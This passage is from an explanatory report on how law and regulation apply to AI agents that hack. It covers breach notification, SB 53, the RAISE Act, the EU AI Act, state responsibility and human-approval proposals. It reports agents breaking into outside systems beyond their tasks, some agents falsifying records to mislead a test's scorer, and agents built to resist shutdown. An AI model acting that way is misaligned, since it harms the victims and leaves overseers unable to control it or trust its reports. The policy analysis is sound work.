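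Four days earlier, several non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents from press reports. Agents allegedly tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database, sent Philadelphia's police a false report and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. Some of these incidents appear to be intrusions, while others are closer to breaches of website terms, so they would raise different legal questions. The non-profits want a court to stop further development of the most advanced models, a far more drastic remedy than Bonta's.

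### Data that an agent takes

Privacy law puts less weight on intent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes any accidental or unlawful access to personal data caused by a security failure. If an agent opened the records of Tarnbrook's European customers, Tarnbrook would normally have to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, Tarnbrook would also have to tell the customers. US states have their own notification laws, usually limited to certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers and bank details.

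These duties fall on the organisation that held the data, which may not know that anything has happened. Two organisations learned of Claude's break-ins only from Anthropic, so their 72 hours would not have started until Anthropic told them.

A company whose agent takes data may have no duty to warn the victim. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. But once the data is on its servers, the company holds personal information it had no right to collect. It has to limit who can see the data and eventually delete it, while keeping enough evidence for the victim and investigators to work out what the agent took.

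### Permission to test

Consent from a system's owner removes the second element of the offence, so a security firm that attacks Tarnbrook's portal under contract commits no crime as long as it stays within the agreed systems. The Budapest Convention also protects people who make or possess hacking tools for authorised testing.

Researchers who look for flaws without permission have less protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but it can withdraw this policy, and companies can still sue. Mishcon de Reya warn that British organisations that go beyond their own systems to defend themselves may also have to depend on prosecutors' discretion. They also warn that real attackers may pose as defenders.

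Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies testing models with safeguards off keep a record of the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved the decision. Such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also help prove one if it shows that managers knew the sandbox was weak and went ahead.

### Strict liability or existing law?

Some lawyers want strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its AI agents cause even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Companies would then have a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including ones that no court would think to demand.

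OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what went wrong in the Hugging Face case. If California's account is right, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting it, so a firm the size of Tarnbrook would have very little chance of proving negligence.

Others think existing law is adequate. Cohen and colleagues believe the CFAA may already cover break-ins like July's, whether one blames the agents or the people who removed their safeguards. Bonta is in effect counting on old nuisance and unfair competition laws to be enough. Supporters can also argue that strict liability would discourage companies from running the tests that reveal what a model can do. Courts have also usually reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, which most hacking does not.

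The case for strict liability is strongest for break-ins during a developer's own tests. The developer chooses the task, removes the filters and builds the sandbox, while the victim has no part in this. Making the developer pay would discourage some tests, but mainly those it couldn't afford to contain properly. The argument is weaker once a model is on sale, because a customer may have given the agent a stolen password or ignored the supplier's instructions. Always making the developer pay would give that customer too little reason to be careful.

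## What do regulation and international law require of developers and states?

A lawsuit can only follow a break-in, but laws in California, New York and the European Union also require developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for disasters, including cyberattacks, and to report them. The two state laws define a disaster so narrowly that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face seems to fall outside both. None of the three laws does much to restrain governments that use AI agents for their own hacking. International law does apply to governments, but its rules are older than AI agents, and states disagree about what hacking it forbids, with or without AI.

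### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company. Employees who assess these risks have legal protection if they report concerns, CalMatters (2025) reported.

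AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database, defines catastrophic risk in two parts. The first is the scale of the harm, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second is the model's conduct, which can be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same clause covers murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without oversight.

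The clause does not specify whose oversight counts. If a criminal approves every exploit that an agent uses to shut down a power grid, the clause might not apply because a person is supervising the attack, although the damage is the same as if the agent had worked alone. A court could decide that an attacker's supervision is not "meaningful" oversight, but the drafters seem to have had runaway agents in mind.

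The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was more than six times the damage threshold, and theft is on the law's list. But people seem to have directed that operation, and nobody has shown that a frontier model contributed materially to it. Espionage will rarely reach the threshold, because stolen designs are hard to value and a fall in the victim's share price does not legally count as damage.

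A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

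Only the fourth kind could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records during a test of hacking, not deception. But they seem to have been trying to mislead the program that scored the test, which may not count as monitoring. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

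OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

### Has California used the law?

Critics have twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. In February 2026, a watchdog group objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". In September, the Midas Project, which may be the same group, complained about the Astra models, saying OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may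 have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Such a complaint is serious because SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 also mainly punishes missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken commitments. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November under older laws, which let the state challenge the break-in itself.

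### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) shows that the Act's thresholds closely match California's, and that it also covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that an Illinois law also starts in 2027.

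New York is still hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of risks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and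 Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber incidents that developers must report | Mostly those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage | Much the same | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 5 days, or 2 if the attack seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
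| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. The European Commission has had the power to impose such fines for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use that power.

The European rules would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than the American ones if OpenAI had been selling the model responsible. But the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on sale. California's SB 53 covers risks inside the company more directly, but its threshold for an incident is far higher. A law that combined SB 53's coverage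 of internal use with the EU's definition of an incident would have covered July's events fairly well.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws' focus on transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing today's sandbox designs into law, but a weaker one for letting companies write the commitments that the state then enforces, since a vague commitment is hard to break. New York may go further. According to Spangler, Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A federal law could displace the state rules, but Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a comprehensive bill, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

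### Governments as users

SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Both exemptions matter more as governments start to use AI agents for hacking.

In the March 2026 cyber strategy, the US president promised to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption", as Just Security notes. Just Security's later article *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that open the way to using their models on classified systems. It also cites press reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations.

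In August a presidential memorandum ordered a federally controlled programme under which private companies may hack foreign criminal groups. The memorandum prohibits operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force. But it treats a group as a permitted target unless US intelligence can clearly show that a foreign government is behind it. It does not exclude AI agents. A company's agent could therefore attack a foreign state that the company had mistaken for a criminal group.

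### The rules between states

Four ideas in international law matter most here:

- Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Most states that have published a position accept that a cyber operation can violate it, though the UK denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in this area. France treats almost any state intrusion into French systems as a violation, while others look for damage or lost function.
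- Non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is free to decide, such as how it runs its elections.
- Due diligence means that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied this in 1949 to mines in Albanian waters, but some governments doubt that it binds them in cyberspace.
- State responsibility decides when a state must answer for a breach. The act has to be attributable to the state, and it has to violate one of the state's obligations.

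International law does not clearly prohibit espionage. No general treaty bans it, most states do it, and few would accept a ban. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers applied existing law to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used can be unlawful. A foreign spy who copies Tarnbrook's pump drawings commits a crime under the law of Tarnbrook's country, but the spy's government may have broken no international rule unless it caused damage while gaining access.

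### When a state's agent goes too far

Suppose a foreign intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy Tarnbrook's drawings and do nothing else. The agent finds a shared account and uses it to enter the network of a customer, a water utility in another country. While exploring, it restarts a control computer, and the pumps that supply a city stop for two days.

The restart is fairly easy to attribute to the state in law because the intelligence service is part of the state, though investigators may struggle to prove who launched the agent. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders. The agent is not an official, but calling it a tool hardly helps the state, because the service itself then carried out the operation.

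Whether the state broke a rule depends on which rule the affected country invokes. The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of intent, so each rule determines whether intent matters. The rule of non-intervention fits poorly because it requires coercion, and an accident does not coerce anyone. Sovereignty fits much better, because leaving a city without water for two days is a serious effect on another country's territory, and there is a good argument that the effect matters more than what the spies intended. If that is right, the state owes compensation for harm it neither ordered nor foresaw.

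The spies' government might reply that nobody could have predicted that the agent would stray from its task. International law excuses some events that are unforeseen and beyond a state's control, but not if the state took on the risk. After the incidents of 2026, a government that launches an agent without firm limits will struggle to argue that it did not know agents stray from their tasks.

A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company's agent does. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases that held health information. The United States is not responsible for that merely because OpenAI is an American company, but it would be if officials had directed the attack, and perhaps if they had known about it and done nothing. It would also be responsible for hacking by companies under the August memorandum,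 because they would be acting under the government's control.

Stricter rules apply in war, when attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take precautions to spare civilians. An agent that its operators cannot confine may be unlawful for that reason alone, even if they word its instructions carefully. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons before using them, and an agent built to cause damage would arguably count as a weapon.

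### What states promised in 2026

The most relevant text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from a 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

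The public knows what the US and China agreed mainly from officials' own accounts. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

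Even if Bessent's account is accurate, what he described would restrain cyber operations very little. Espionage is often the work of intelligence services and may not count as a military decision, and a person who picks a target once and does nothing more would still count as "involved". The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington announced after an earlier summit, in September, may be more useful. A government whose AI agent had entered the other country's networks by mistake could use it to explain what had happened before the other side assumed the intrusion was deliberate.

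### Proposals short of a ban

The 2026 report on HACCAs, agents able to run a whole cyber campaign unsupervised, argues against trying to ban them. Just Security's article on that report points out that attempts at cyber arms control have rarely got far, and that states have not managed to agree on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons either. It proposes narrower limits:

- States should promise not to use such agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons.
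- They should confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilians apply to agents.
- In the US, high-risk offensive operations should need approval from the top of the executive branch, based on a written risk assessment, as covert action already does.

The full report adds that a person should watch any operation meant to destroy physical systems and be able to halt it immediately. It also recommends that governments set deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving autonomous agents, and suggests a clearing house to combine reports from different victims.

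The second proposal, to extend the norm on critical infrastructure that UN experts agreed in 2015 to AI agents, would not cover the agent that stopped the city's water. The norm covers operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, and the stoppage was an accident. To cover such accidents, states would need to promise more, for example to keep agents off any network from which they could reach a control system.

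A reliable off switch is also hard to build. The operator must be able to stop the agent at any time without the enemy being able to do the same, and the agent is built to resist shutdown. The HACCA report suggests a second, simpler program that monitors the agent and can shut it down, but says that many such safeguards are untested.

The later Just Security article proposes guardrails for the August programme, including tests on realistic cyber ranges, real-time monitoring, records that nobody can alter, a shorter list of permitted targets, and heavier penalties for negligent companies. It also calls for officials to notify Congress whenever they approve or reject an AI system for the programme, and whenever an operation exceeds its limits.

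Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US military academy at West Point, describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. The deficit consists of technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust in agents, inadequate governance and the risk of escalation. They argue that these problems reinforce one another, which makes it difficult to solve any one alone. For instance, if a commander at Tarnbrook's attacker can't tell why an agent proposes to enter a water utility, the commander has no sound basis for approving it, and a rule requiring approval achieves little.

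Their research agenda therefore separates problems that need basic progress first from those that researchers can tackle in parallel. It is based on three months of weekly discussions among the authors, supported by a literature review and advice from anonymous experts, so it reflects informed judgement rather than measurement. They also write from a military perspective and assume that agents will become a routine part of cyber operations, which largely excludes the option of not using them.

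### Can anyone check?

Limits on autonomous cyber agents are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles, while a state can copy and hide software. Showing an inspector how an agent works would also reveal the flaws it exploits, and the owners of the vulnerable systems would fix them. A promise that a human will approve each attack is especially hard to check, because victims can rarely tell from their logs whether anyone did. Promises not to attack certain targets are easier to check, since a hospital, for example, knows that it was attacked even if identifying the attacker takes months. This is a good reason for states to negotiate about targets first.

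Rivalry makes states more likely to break promises that no one verifies. The table shows invented payoffs for a state deciding whether to keep a person approving the main steps of its operations. The payoffs leave out the harm accidents could cause.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps approval | 3 | 1 |
| State automates | 4 | 2 |

Automating gains a state one point whatever its rival does. But if both automate, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if neither did. A treaty helps only if the expected penalty for cheating is greater than the one-point gain. If a cheat has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed five points.

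If a state that automates also loses more than one point on average through accidents, keeping human approval becomes the better choice, even against a rival that automates. But a state counts only the losses it bears itself. If its agent cuts off another country's water and it never has to compensate anyone, it doesn't have this reason to be careful. Clear rules on state responsibility would therefore weaken the incentive to automate, as well as compensate victims.

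### Is human approval too slow?

People can't keep up with agents that act within seconds if they have to approve every command, but this usual argument against requiring approval is much less convincing for the few decisions that matter most. In the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, Claude worked on an exploit for hours, and the operators then took minutes to approve it. Spies who hope to stay for months can easily tolerate that delay.

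The need for speed is a better argument for acting without human approval in defence than in attack. If an intruder's agent can copy Tarnbrook's drawings in ten minutes, a program that has to wait for a manager before it disables an account will often be too late. Disabling an account on one's own network is also easy to reverse and harms no other country. A rule could allow this without approval and still require approval for breaking into someone else's systems.

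Approval also has to be more than a formality. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code let most of the dangerous commands through, and an officer who approves dozens of requests a night may do no better. If a treaty required only a human "in the loop", a state could easily comply by having a tired officer approve requests without checking them.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to human oversight than speed, because spies who fear detection have good reason to let an agent work for weeks without contact. The operators could set limits in advance, such as a list of permitted networks and a date for the agent to shut itself down. Those limits would have to hold with nobody watching, against an agent designed to defeat security measures. The HACCA report concludes that where operators cannot meet its standards, the risk of losing control probably makes high-risk uses unjustifiable.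 A serious requirement of human oversight would in effect ban agents that nobody can contact from networks that control a city's water.
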